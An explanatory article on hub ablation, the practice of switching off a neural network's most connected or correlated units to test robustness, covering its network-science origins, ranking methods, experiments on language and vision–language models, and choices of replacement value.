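# Switching off highly connected units to test a neural network's robustness

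## Ablation, hubs and what the test asks

Hub ablation tests how well a trained neural network withstands damage to its units. The experimenter ranks the units by how strongly they connect to the rest of the network, switches off the highest-ranked ones, and measures how much worse the output becomes. The idea comes from network science, which studies systems such as the Internet as sets of points joined by links. Physicists showed in 2000 that some networks are barely affected by losing points at random but break apart when they lose the few best-connected ones. Hub ablation assumes that the output of a neural network depends most on the units with the strongest connections, which can hold for some networks and not others.

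### The parts of a neural network

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a label, through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, also known as nodes or neurons. A unit is one number that the network computes at a given layer, and the value it takes for a particular input is its activation. In the simplest design, the fully connected network, each unit receives the activation of every unit in the layer before it. The network multiplies each of those activations by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function f:

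aₖ = f(w₁ₖa₁ + w₂ₖa₂ + … + wₙₖaₙ + bₖ)

Here w₁ₖ is the weight on the link from unit 1 to unit k, and so on. A common choice of f turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed while the activations change from one input to the next. *Deep Neural Networks via Complex Network Theory* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) treats such a network as a graph, with units as nodes and weights as the strengths of the links between them. Calling a unit well connected makes sense only with some picture of this kind.

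Language models mostly use a different design, the transformer, which processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in, so what an early layer adds remains available to all later layers. Each layer includes a feed-forward block, which expands the vector into a larger set of hidden units, applies a nonlinear function, and then shrinks the result back to the width of the residual stream using a weight matrix called the down-projection. Each hidden unit has one fixed set of weights in this matrix, and its contribution to the residual stream is its activation times those weights.

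In a transformer, "unit" can mean either a hidden unit, which belongs to one layer, or a coordinate of the residual stream, which every layer can read from and write to. Switching off a hidden unit and switching off a coordinate are interventions of different sizes, so a study has to state which kind of unit it counted.

The usual measure of damage to a language model is perplexity, calculated on a passage of real text. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the log loss for that token is −log p. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely candidates. Lower is better, with 1 for perfect prediction and no upper limit. Each extra unit of average loss multiplies perplexity by about 2.7, so a badly damaged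 model can have a perplexity orders of magnitude higher than the intact model's.

Ablating a unit means replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. Zero is the simplest value, but the choice affects the result. Neuroscientists call the same kind of operation a lesion. *Identifying specular highlights* lesioned the units of a small trained vision network one at a time, by setting all of a unit's weights to zero, and recomputed the loss on 15,000 images after each lesion. The rest of the network is not retrained to adapt, so an ablation measures how much the trained network relies on the unit. A network trained without that unit from the start might do just as well.

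### Where the test comes from

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compares two kinds of artificial network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. The "exponential" kind has randomly placed links, so nearly every node has close to the average of four. The "scale-free" kind grows one node at a time, and each new node is more likely to attach to nodes that already have many links. As a result, most nodes have very few links, while a handful have a great many. A node's degree is its number of links, and the nodes with a high degree are called hubs.

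They then deleted nodes either at random, to represent ordinary failure, or in order of degree starting with the highest, to represent a deliberate attack. They measured the average length of the shortest path between two nodes and the size of the largest group of nodes that remained connected. They repeated the experiment on a map of the Internet, in which each node is a whole domain rather than a single machine, and on a sample of the web.

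| Network | Random removal | Removal of the best-connected nodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential model, 10,000 nodes | Paths lengthen steadily; the network breaks up at about 28% removed | Much the same as random removal |
| Scale-free model, 10,000 nodes | Path length unchanged at 5% removed; a large group survives even at 45% | Path length doubles at 5%; break-up at about 18% |
| Internet domains, 6,209 nodes | Path length unchanged at 2.5% | Path length more than triples at 2.5%; break-up at about 3% |
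| Web sample, 325,729 nodes | Path length constant after a slight rise | Break-up at about 6.7% |

On the Internet map, 3% is fewer than 200 nodes. (A later review by two of the three authors, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, puts the share of Internet nodes that one can remove at random without lengthening the paths at 60%, where the original paper has 2.5%. Both give 3% for the break-up under attack.)

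A node removed at random from a scale-free network almost always has few links, so its loss interrupts hardly any paths. Removing hubs does more damage because they carry the short routes between the other nodes. The exponential network has practically no hubs, so the order of removal makes little difference. Similarly, ranking a neural network's units by connectedness only identifies unusual units if connectedness is very unequal. If all units are about equally connected, removing the highest-ranked ones amounts to removing units at random.

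Neuroscientists took up the same experiment. Kaiser (2014), in *Common Connectome Constraints*, gives the standard expectation that nervous systems with hubs are vulnerable to losing them, but adds that hubs in brains tend to connect to one another, which makes the network more resilient. Gal, Amsalem and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Hub Neurons in Modulating Cortical Dynamics*, ran the experiment on a detailed simulation of a small piece of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. They ranked the neurons by total degree (the number of cells that send signals to a neuron plus the number that receive signals from it), deleted the highest-ranked first, and compared the outcome with that of deleting the same number at random.

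Deleting the hubs left almost all the remaining neurons in a single connected group, just as random deletion did. Finer measures of structure changed modestly. With 5,000 hubs gone, the average path between two neurons grew from 2.48 to 2.69 steps, and the tendency of a neuron's neighbours to connect to each other dropped from 0.029 to 0.025. The effect on activity was larger. In one of its simulated states, the intact circuit fires in synchronised bursts about once a second. Deleting 2,977 hubs, a little under a tenth of the circuit, markedly reduced the number of bursts, and deleting 7,993 stopped them entirely, whereas random deletions of the same size left the bursting unchanged.

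Cell type explained part of that gap. More than 97% of the deleted hubs were excitatory neurons, compared with 85% of the whole circuit. Random deletions with the same mix of cell types as the hubs did more harm than fully random ones, but still less than hub deletions. In a second state, where the circuit fires asynchronously, deleting hubs still had a larger effect than deleting random neurons, but by a smaller margin. The simulated circuit also had no task, so losing synchrony was a large change in behaviour but can't be counted as an error.

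### Why the analogy does not carry over directly

Counting links can't identify the most highly connected units in a fully connected layer, because every unit is linked to every unit in the layers before and after it. In a hidden layer between 784 inputs and 10 outputs, for example, each unit has exactly 794 links, so all the units tie. Link counts can differ between units in networks trained with most of their links missing, but ordinary dense layers need another definition of "highly connected".

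One way to identify hubs is to add up the weights on each unit's links, a total that network scientists call its strength. *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain* reports targeted deletions of brain regions both by number of connections and by summed strength, so there is a precedent for using strength instead of a count. In artificial networks, however, weights can be negative and, as La Malfa and colleagues point out, can cancel against positive ones. The other way is to ignore the weights and call two units connected if their activations rise and fall together across many inputs. Kaiser distinguishes this "functional" connectivity from physical connectivity and warns that two nodes can show it merely because both receive the same input. A unit may be a hub under only one of these definitions.

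More fundamentally, a router passes a message on unchanged, so the message arrives if a path survives, whereas a unit computes a new number from all its inputs. In a fully connected network, signals can still travel from input to output as long as one unit survives in each hidden layer, so the network almost never "breaks up" in the sense that Albert and his co-authors measured. Its output may become worthless long before that. Even for the Internet, counting paths omits the effect of load. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* acknowledges that when a busy router disappears, its traffic moves to other routers, which may not have the capacity for it.

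Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, give a clear example of what can happen when nodes compute. They evolved a network of 19 units to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It played moderately well, scoring 337 on average against 148 for random play. One of its output units stood for "no action". Deleting that unit and all 11 of its connections had little effect on the score, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut. The self-connection was inhibitory and kept the unit's activation low. Without it, input from elsewhere raised the activation until the network kept selecting "no action" and the player froze. If damage depended only on how many paths survived, cutting one connection could not do more harm than deleting the unit and all its connections, including that one.

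### Hubs, hot-spots and two kinds of robustness

A hub-ablation test checks whether hubs are also hot-spots. A hub is a unit with strong total connection to other units. A hot-spot is a unit whose removal changes the output a great deal, whether or not it is a hub. Researchers can find hubs by inspecting the weights or recording activations, but they have to remove units to find hot-spots.

*The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (Doyle, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) compares several small networks whose nodes have the same degrees but are wired differently. In one, the high-degree nodes sit at the centre, as in the scale-free picture. In another, modelled on the backbone of the American academic network Internet2, they sit at the edge, where a router with many links serves many slow users, while a few low-degree, high-capacity routers form the core. The second design carried about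 a hundred times as much traffic. Deleting its hubs cut off only the slow users attached to them, and deleting core routers with few links did the most damage. Doyle and colleagues argue that the real Internet, at the level of routers, looks much more like this second design. Albert and colleagues used a map of domains rather than routers, so the two studies do not flatly contradict each other on the facts. But since networks with the same degrees had opposite outcomes, degree alone is not enough to identify the nodes whose loss would do the most damage.

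There is still some reason to expect overlap in neural networks. *Characterizing Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks via Complex Networks* (2021) suggests that a unit of unusually high strength passes on a stronger signal than its neighbours, which may mean either that signals spread unevenly through the layer or that the unit carries a relevant portion of the information for the task. Only a unit that carries such information should be a hot-spot. The weights alone do not show which units those are, so hub ablation is needed to test whether the hubs are among them.

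"Robustness" can also mean two different things. Structural robustness means keeping performance on ordinary inputs when internal parts are removed or damaged. *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* (2026) tested this by deleting links at random from trained networks, without retraining them. Accuracy on the test set declined gradually and reached its minimum when around 80% of links had been removed. Input robustness means that an intact network keeps its performance when the inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or hostile, such as a blurred photograph or an image altered to fool the classifier. A network could have one kind of robustness without the other, and hub ablation directly measures only the structural kind.

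A hub-ablation experiment requires choosing which units to switch off, what to put in place of their activations, and how to measure the damage. In a language model, one might switch off the hundred hidden units in one layer with the largest down-projection weights, replace each unit's activation with its average over a sample of text, and measure perplexity on a different sample. Gal and colleagues deleted the neurons of highest total degree, along with their synapses, and put nothing in their place. The damage was severe when measured by the rate of synchronised bursts, but almost nil when measured by the size of the largest connected group.

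## Choosing which units to switch off

The surest way to find the units a network depends on most is to switch off each one in turn and measure the damage. This takes one full evaluation per unit, and it misses units that matter only in combination. A small language model can have 896 coordinates in its residual stream, which form 400,960 pairs and about 10²¹ different groups of nine. Nobody can test them all, so experimenters rank the units by a quantity that takes less computation and switch off the highest-ranked ones.

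The usual alternatives to connectedness are activation size and gradient size, and an experiment that switches off highly connected units needs at least one of them for comparison. If removing the most active units does as much harm as removing the most connected ones, measuring connections was unnecessary. Rankings that take more computation use a unit's sensitivity to added noise, or its Shapley value, which averages its contribution over many different sets of removed units.

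### Adding up the weights

The cheapest ranking requires no data. For each unit k, one adds up the weights on its incoming and outgoing links, ignoring their signs so that they cannot cancel:

sₖ = Σᵢ |wᵢₖ| + Σⱼ |wₖⱼ|

The first sum runs over every unit i that feeds unit k, and the second over every unit j that unit k feeds. A unit with a high total can still pass on very little if its activation is close to zero on almost every input.

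The total also depends on how the weights are scaled, even when the scaling doesn't change the network's output. For example, suppose a unit that turns negative sums into zero has incoming weights that add up to 3 and outgoing weights that add up to 2. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its activation ten times as large. If its outgoing weights are also divided by 10, each outgoing link delivers exactly what it did before, so the network's output is the same on every input. But the unit's strength rises from 5 to 30.2. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different hubs. Multiplying the incoming total by the outgoing total avoids this problem, since 3 × 2 = 30 × 0.2.

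### Degree in a correlation graph

To rank units by correlated activity instead, the experimenter runs the network on some text, notes each unit's activation at every token t, and computes the Pearson correlation for every pair of units:

rᵢⱼ = Σₜ (aᵢ(t) − āᵢ)(aⱼ(t) − āⱼ) / √[Σₜ (aᵢ(t) − āᵢ)² × Σₜ (aⱼ(t) − āⱼ)²]

Here āᵢ is the average activation of unit i over the tokens. The result is +1 if two units rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 if one rises in exact proportion as the other falls, and 0 if there is no linear relation between them. He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, define a unit's degree as the sum of the absolute values of its correlations:

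dᵢ = Σⱼ |rᵢⱼ|

Dropping the absolute value signs gives a different ranking, as a made-up layer of four units shows. Suppose that r₁₂ = 0.9, r₁₃ = −0.8, r₁₄ = 0.1, r₂₃ = −0.5, r₂₄ = 0.2 and r₃₄ = 0. Leaving out each unit's correlation with itself, which would add 1 to every total, the sums are:

| Unit | Absolute degree | Signed sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.3 | −1.3 |
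| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Unit 1 has the highest absolute degree. Unit 2 has the highest signed sum, and unit 4 has a higher signed sum than unit 1 even though unit 4 is almost unrelated to the others.

Absolute values are the better choice for the residual stream because the sign of a coordinate there is arbitrary in many models. In the Qwen2.5 language models, for example, reversing the sign of a coordinate and of every weight that writes to it or reads from it leaves the output unchanged. Reversing unit 3 in the example turns −0.8 and −0.5 into 0.8 and 0.5. The signed sums become 1.8, 1.6, 1.3 and 0.3, so unit 1 now has the largest, while the absolute degrees do not change.

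Two units in the same layer have no weight between them, so a link in this graph never represents a direct connection in the network. The units correlate because the same earlier units feed both, the possibility Kaiser warned about in brains. A single token can also produce a strong correlation. Suppose two units vary independently over 500 tokens, each with a standard deviation of 1, except that both take the value 100 at one token. That token alone brings their correlation to about 0.95. Units that spike together like this will have high degrees even if they are unrelated on every other token.

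Correlation graphs take more memory than weight sums because the number of entries grows with the square of the number of units. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives about 0.6 million entries per layer for a model with 768 units in each layer and over 26 million for one with 5,120. Researchers often keep only the strongest correlations to save memory, which can change the ranking again. Counting only links of at least 0.5 in size leaves units 1, 2 and 3 in the example tied with two links each.

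### Activation size and gradient size

Ranking by activation size means averaging |aₖ(t)| over a sample of text, which requires only a single run through the sample. However, large activations need not carry any information. A unit that always has the value 50 works like a bias, yet it may rank first. It can't be included in a correlation graph, because a constant has no correlation with anything. Setting the unit to zero could still ruin the output, because training fitted the later weights to a constant 50.

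A gradient measures how steeply the loss L changes as a unit's activation changes slightly. Ranking by gradient size uses the average of |∂L/∂aₖ|. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, list gradients among the established ways of finding important units. One run forwards through the network and one backwards gives the gradients of all units together, so the method is far cheaper than removing them individually. Multiplying by the activation gives an estimate of what zeroing the unit would do:

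L(with aₖ = 0) − L ≈ −aₖ × ∂L/∂aₖ

The estimate assumes that the slope is constant from the current activation to zero. Suppose instead that the loss varies with one unit's activation a as (a − 5)², and that a is currently 5. The slope is zero, so the unit ranks last, but zeroing it raises the loss by 25.

### Removing the hubs of a language model

The most direct evidence on hubs in language models comes from Zheng and colleagues. They built correlation graphs for three families of openly available models (GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5), using passages of 256 to 1,024 tokens. Each unit is one coordinate of the residual stream at a given layer. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, has 896 units per layer, and the 14-billion-parameter model has 5,120.

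The researchers first checked whether the graph for a passage indicates how well the model predicts that passage. For GPT-2, a small network trained on the correlations accounted for about 91% of the variation in perplexity between passages, compared with 39% for a similar network trained on the activations. This shows that the correlations predict performance but not that they influence it, so the researchers went on to remove units.

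Before doing so, Zheng and colleagues tested whether the same units are hubs on every input. They averaged the graphs of the 0.5-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models over a body of text and took the 50 units with the highest degree. Nearly 40 of the 50 were hubs in every sample's graph. (The text came from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, according to the main text, but from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, according to the figure caption.) They call this core a default network, by analogy with the stable pattern of connectivity that neuroscientists find in human brains.

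This is good evidence that the list of hubs depends little on the passage, so an experimenter can rank the units on one text and switch them off on another. It is weaker evidence that the hubs are important, because units that spike together at a token every passage contains, such as the first token, would also rank as hubs every time.

The removal experiment held 1% of the units in one middle layer at zero for every token and measured the model's accuracy on the MMLU test. It covered five sizes of Qwen2.5, with about 9 units removed from the smallest model and 51 from the largest. Removing random units reduced accuracy by less than 1%, while removing the most active units reduced it by at least 20%. Removing the units of highest degree did more harm than removing the most active units in all five models, reducing accuracy by 45.4%, 57.5%, 61.6%, 66.6% and 69.8%, from the smallest model to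 the largest.

These figures could mean percentage points or shares of the original score, and the text does not specify which. Each MMLU question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Another result in the same paper allows a rough estimate for the 1.5-billion model, where a different removal cost 11.73% and left accuracy just over 51%:

- If the drops are percentage points, the intact model scored about 63%, and removing the hubs left it at about 5%.
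- If the drops are shares of the original score, the intact model scored about 58%, and removing the hubs left it at about 25%.

A score of 5% is much lower than guessing would produce, so it would suggest that the model had stopped giving answers in a form that could be scored. A score of 25% would mean that the model still picked an option but did no better than chance. In both cases the model has lost the ability to do the test, but we can't tell from the estimate which case applies.

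Larger models start with higher scores and so have further to fall, which is a simpler explanation for the increase from 45.4% to 69.8% than a greater dependence on hubs. If the drops are shares of the intact scores and all five models fell to 25%, the bottom of the scale, their intact scores would have been about 46%, 59%, 65%, 75% and 83%, which would be unremarkable for models of these sizes.

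Zheng and colleagues also zeroed the lowest-degree units in a middle layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell by 2.86% when they removed 10% of the units and by 11.73% when they removed 25%. Removing the bottom 10% of the ranking therefore did far less harm than removing the top 1%. In their comparison, WANDA, an existing method for shrinking models, left accuracy at 30% after removing 25% of the units. However, they do not report removing 10% or 25% at random, so it is unclear how much of the resilience is due to the removed units' low degree and how much to most units in the layer being dispensable.

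### Hubs in models that read images

He and colleagues applied the same approach to vision–language models, which take an image along with a text prompt. These models turn the image into tokens and process them in one sequence with the words. They computed the correlations over all of these tokens and took the 1% of units with the highest absolute degree as hubs. The hubs recurred more consistently across samples than the most active units did, particularly in the middle layers.

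For each image and question, Zheng and colleagues zeroed 1% of the units in one layer, choosing them by degree, by activation size or at random. They tested InternVL3-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B with questions about photographs and about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Choosing units by degree reduced accuracy the most on both kinds of question. The three methods ranked in the same order in a third model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on the computer-generated scenes.

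Removing hubs did the most damage around layer 11 in InternVL3-1B and layer 0 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the correlation graph was most useful for predicting answers at around layer 27, so the most predictive layer was not the most vulnerable one. This is probably because an error introduced at layer 0 passes through every later layer, while an error near the end passes through only a few.

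He and colleagues also scaled hubs up and down instead of removing them. They scaled one hub in InternVL3-1B and five in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, leaving all other activations unchanged. Small changes reduced accuracy substantially, and increases did about as much harm as decreases. Loss of information doesn't easily explain this, because a unit scaled up by a fixed factor still carries the same information. The result fits better with the idea that the later layers only work properly when these units stay within a narrow range. The experiment scaled only hubs, though, so it can't show that their range is narrower than that of other units.

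In a further test, the activation of one unit in the most strongly connected pair was replaced with its partner's activation, that activation with its sign reversed, or random numbers. Copying the partner did little harm and sometimes slightly improved accuracy. Random numbers caused a moderate decline, and the reversed activation caused the largest decline, even though it contains as much information as the copy and the random numbers contain none. The damage depended on how wrong the new value was, which is a reason for caution about any result obtained by setting units to zero.

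According to the paper, its graphs describe which units vary together, "rather than a literal wiring diagram of the model", and the recurrence of hubs in the middle layers is not direct evidence that hubs combine visual and verbal information. The poster that He and colleagues made for the study makes stronger claims, that hubs in the middle layers "mediate" this combination and that "Hubs are causal". Switching off the hubs changed the answers, which supports a limited causal claim but does not show what the hubs contribute when the model runs normally.

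### Functional networks

Instead of scoring units one at a time, Liu and colleagues looked for groups of units that are active together. They used independent component analysis, a method that neuroscientists apply to brain scans. It treats each unit's activation as a mixture of a few underlying signals:

aᵢ(t) = cᵢ₁s₁(t) + cᵢ₂s₂(t) + … + cᵢₘsₘ(t)

Each s is a signal that varies from token to token, and each c, called a loading, gives the strength of that signal in unit i. The method estimates both from the recordings. It first rescales the recordings to remove all linear correlations, then looks for signals that are as statistically independent of one another as possible. The units with loadings above a threshold on one signal form a functional network. Each unit is either in a network or not, and it can belong to several. The experimenter has to choose both the threshold and the number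 of signals.

Liu and colleagues count each coordinate of each feed-forward block's output, after the down-projection, as a unit, which differs from the definition in the correlation studies. GPT-2 has 12 such blocks with 768 outputs each, or 9,216 units. Masking a unit removes what one block adds to one coordinate of the residual stream. The other layers' contributions remain, so this is a smaller intervention than zeroing the coordinate itself.

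They extracted ten networks from GPT-2 and masked each in turn while the model sorted news articles by topic. The intact model was right 86% of the time. Masking one network of 36 units reduced accuracy to 57%, and masking another of only 15 units, 0.16% of the total, reduced it to 68%. But masking a different 15-unit network or the largest network, with 72 units, made almost no difference (85% in both cases). For six of the ten networks, masking reduced accuracy by less than three percentage points. Knowing that a unit belongs to a functional network is therefore a poor guide to its importance unless one also knows which network.

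Masking all ten together, which Liu and colleagues put at less than 2% of the units, did much more damage than masking 15% at random:

| Model and task | Intact | 15% masked at random | Ten networks masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, news topics | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| GPT-2, positive or negative review | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2, recognising paraphrases | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, news topics | 0.72 | not reported | 0.00 |
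| Qwen2.5-3B, positive or negative review | 0.84 | not reported | 0.00 |
| ChatGLM3-6B, news topics | 0.91 | not reported | 0.00 |
| ChatGLM3-6B, positive or negative review | 0.94 | not reported | 0.14 |

Very low scores, such as the zeros, are hard to interpret. Guessing whether a review is positive or negative gives 50%, and GPT-2, which Liu and colleagues had trained further on each task, fell to about that level. The other two models had to write out their answers in response to a prompt, so when they scored zero, they must have been producing text that did not count as an answer. Liu and colleagues describe the damage as a loss of the ability to write coherent and relevant text. For these two models, the scores don't show whether the masked units had anything to do with news topics or reviews specifically.

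A reverse experiment kept the units that belonged to functional networks and masked all the others. In GPT-2, keeping 128 networks, which contained 830 units (9% of the total), gave 85% accuracy on news topics. Keeping only ten networks, with 86 units, gave 68%. Qwen2.5-3B scored 12% with 1,876 units, less than 1% with 7,423, and 73% with 10,274. Because keeping more units sometimes lowered accuracy, the networks' effects do not simply add up.

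The evidence that these networks recur from one text to another is weaker for larger models. Liu and colleagues took ten networks from a pooled sample as templates and looked for similar ones in 100 further texts of each type. They counted a match when the units shared by two networks made up more than a fifth of all the units in either. GPT-2 gave dozens of matches for most templates. With Qwen2.5-3B, five of the ten templates had 50 or more matches in at least one type of text, and the other five never had more than 17. ChatGLM3-6B gave hardly any, and never more than eight for one template in one type of text. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their work among more networks, so ten templates are too few to capture it.

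### Degree as a guide to hot-spots

These experiments provide reasonable evidence that the most correlated units in a layer include hot-spots. In five sizes of Qwen2.5 and three vision–language models, removing the top 1% of units by degree did more damage than removing the top 1% by activation size, and much more than removing units at random. Liu and colleagues provide less evidence for this. They showed that small groups of co-active units, which they call networks, can be essential, but they did not rank units by degree, and a unit can belong to a network without being a hub.

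It is less clear that high degree causes the damage. In principle, a highly correlated unit should be easier to do without. Two units with a correlation of 0.9 share 81% of their variance, so either one holds most of the information a later layer could get from the other. The swap experiment by He and colleagues fits this, since the model still worked well when one unit of a pair took on its partner's activation. Removing hubs as a group could also remove their duplicates, but removing nine units out of 896 may well leave plenty of correlated units in place, so lost information is not an obvious explanation for a complete collapse.

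Another possibility is that hubs have unusual activations, so setting them to zero disrupts the later layers whatever information they carry. Comparing hubs with the most active units only partly rules this out, because Zheng and colleagues do not report how many units the two lists share. Switching off the units on either list does serious damage, so a few units that appear on both could account for much of the effect. Switching off only the hubs that are not among the most active units would be a better test of whether degree matters.

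The findings also apply to a narrow kind of hub. Both correlation studies rank units within a single layer, and their main removals only set units to zero. The hubs in Zheng and colleagues' experiment are coordinates of the residual stream, and removing 1% of them is more drastic than removing 1% of the hidden units in a feed-forward block. None of these experiments chooses units by their summed weights. A unit with large weights may have low correlations and vice versa, so the results give little indication of what would happen if a network lost the units with the largest summed weights.

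## Choosing what replaces the activation

Zheng and colleagues set their hubs to zero, so the collapse could have come from losing the information the hubs carried or from the zeros themselves disrupting later layers. The main way to distinguish these causes is to try other replacement values.

Write aₖ(x) for the activation of unit k on input x. Researchers mostly choose among six replacements:

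| Method | Value that replaces aₖ(x) | What the damage measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | Loss of everything the unit contributes, including any constant part |
| Mean | āₖ, the unit's average over a sample of inputs | Loss of the unit's variation around its average |
| Peak | The unit's most common value in the sample (the fullest bin of a histogram) | Loss of the unit's departures from its resting value |
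| Resample | aₖ(x′), where x′ is a random other input | Effect of a normal value that has nothing to do with x |
| Counterfactual | aₖ(x̃), where x̃ is a version of x with a different right answer | Effect of the difference between x and x̃ |
| Optimal | c*, the constant that does the least damage | Smallest damage possible once the unit carries no information |

If M(x) is the normal output, M(x, c) the output with unit k held at c, and L a measure of how far apart two outputs are, then the optimal constant is:

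c* = the value of c that minimises the average over x of L(M(x, c), M(x))

Counterfactual ablation is resampling with a carefully chosen input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". Activations from "The Louvre is in" help locate the parts that deal with the landmark, while activations from an Italian translation help locate the parts that store the language. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) classes this method as a partial ablation because the matched input shares most of its content with the original, so the new value can still carry information about the original. The other five methods are total ablations, because the new value is independent of the input.

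### Losing a constant and losing information

Suppose a unit's activation has a mean of 8.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the unit feeds a unit in the next layer through a weight of 1. Setting the activation to zero lowers the second unit's input by 8.0 on average, which is 16 times the standard deviation. Setting it to its mean typically changes that input by about 0.5.

For any constant c, the average squared change has two parts:

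average of (aₖ − c)² = (āₖ − c)² + σₖ²

Here σₖ is the unit's standard deviation. Zeroing the unit gives an expected squared change of 64 + 0.25 = 64.25, where 64 is the squared mean and 0.25 is the variance. Mean ablation gives only the variance, 0.25. Resampling gives 2σₖ² = 0.5, because the old and new values both vary. Over 99% of the squared change from zeroing comes from removing the unit's mean, which is constant and so carries no information about the input.

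Zeroing the unit and adding 8.0 to the bias of the unit it feeds would restore the constant without restoring any information, and the result would be identical to mean ablation. Zeroing a large, nearly constant unit therefore mostly tests whether the network can work without a bias. That may be the right test for faulty hardware that silences units, but it is poor evidence that the unit carries important information.

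*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the same split for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one token to another. It writes a head's output as a reference mean plus a deviation that depends on the input. Zeroing removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The paper uses zeroing, but treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the head "under complete removal".

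Mean ablation also depends on the sample used to compute the mean. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that it deletes only the information that varies across the sample. If every text in the sample is English, a unit that indicates to later layers that the text is English keeps its usual value, so mean ablation does not show whether the network relies on that signal.

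### Values the network never produces

In the example, zero is also off-distribution, meaning that the unit never takes that value in normal running. Training never adjusted the later layers to handle it, so they may fail for reasons that have little to do with missing information. Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm from the new value "spoofing". Spoofing can make the network treat the input as a different one, or put the network in a state that no input would produce.

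The mean can be off-distribution too. The unit in the example might output 8.5 whenever the subject of a sentence is plural and 7.5 whenever it is singular. If both are equally common, its mean is still 8.0 and its standard deviation still 0.5, but it never outputs 8.0. Replacing several units with their means can also produce a combination of activations that never occurs. If exactly one of two units is active on every input, mean-ablating both leaves both partly active.

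Resampling avoids the second problem if the values for all the removed units come from the same other input, but those values will still be inconsistent with the activations of the units left in place. This may especially affect hubs ranked by correlated activity, because almost any replacement breaks the correlations. Removing hubs could then harm the network more than removing other units, even if the hubs carried no extra information.

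Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found signs of off-distribution behaviour inside GPT-2. They did the reverse of ablation, corrupting a prompt and then restoring the activations of one part of the model from a clean run to see whether the right answer came back. In one task, the model had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Some attention heads copy the right name to the output, and on clean prompts they put 58% of their attention on that name.

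When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", these heads behaved normally and attended to "John", the new correct answer. When they instead added random noise to the model's representation of the second "John", the heads split their attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring a group of earlier heads fully recovered the preference for the original answer after the name change, but only about half of it after the noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that the noise disrupted how the heads worked as well as removing information.

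The choice of replacement also affected where knowledge appeared to be. Zhang and Nanda restored groups of feed-forward blocks in a larger version of GPT-2 while it completed factual statements. When they used noise, the effect of restoring the blocks peaked clearly in the early-middle layers, and this peak was two to five times as high as the peak with substituted words.

### Looking for a better constant

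Pochinkov and his co-authors proposed peak ablation as a way to stay close to normal values. Their idea is that a unit has a resting value when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that moving the unit away from that value adds noise. To test this, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, removed random sets of units from the attention layers of four transformers. Two of the models predict the next token (OPT and Mistral), one fills in missing words (RoBERTa) and one labels images (ViT). The table gives the percentage of correct first choices with half the units removed, averaged over three random selections:

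| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (intact) | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resample | 26.0–29.9 | 17.9–27.0 | 16.1–24.8 | 39.3 |

Peak ablation did the least damage in the three text models, though by a small margin. In ViT, the differences between the constants were well within the variation between selections. With 90% of units removed, zeroing left RoBERTa with 11.2% and peak ablation left it with 6.4%, so the best constant also depends on how many units are removed.

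Most of these attention units centre on zero, so the three constants are close together. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about units like the one that averages 8.0. Resampling did badly, but its replacement values came from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels. Values from ordinary text might have done less harm.

Li and Janson searched directly for the constant that does the least damage, starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent, the method also used to train networks. No total ablation can do better than the best constant, because any uninformative replacement is either a constant or a random choice among constants. The damage from a random choice is an average of the damage from each constant, and an average cannot be lower than the lowest value in it.

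They compared the methods on GPT-2 small with the task about names, ablating one attention head or one whole feed-forward block at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. All these methods remove the same information, so the extra damage from the other three must come from spoofing. By this measure, about nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component did not come from losing the information it carried.

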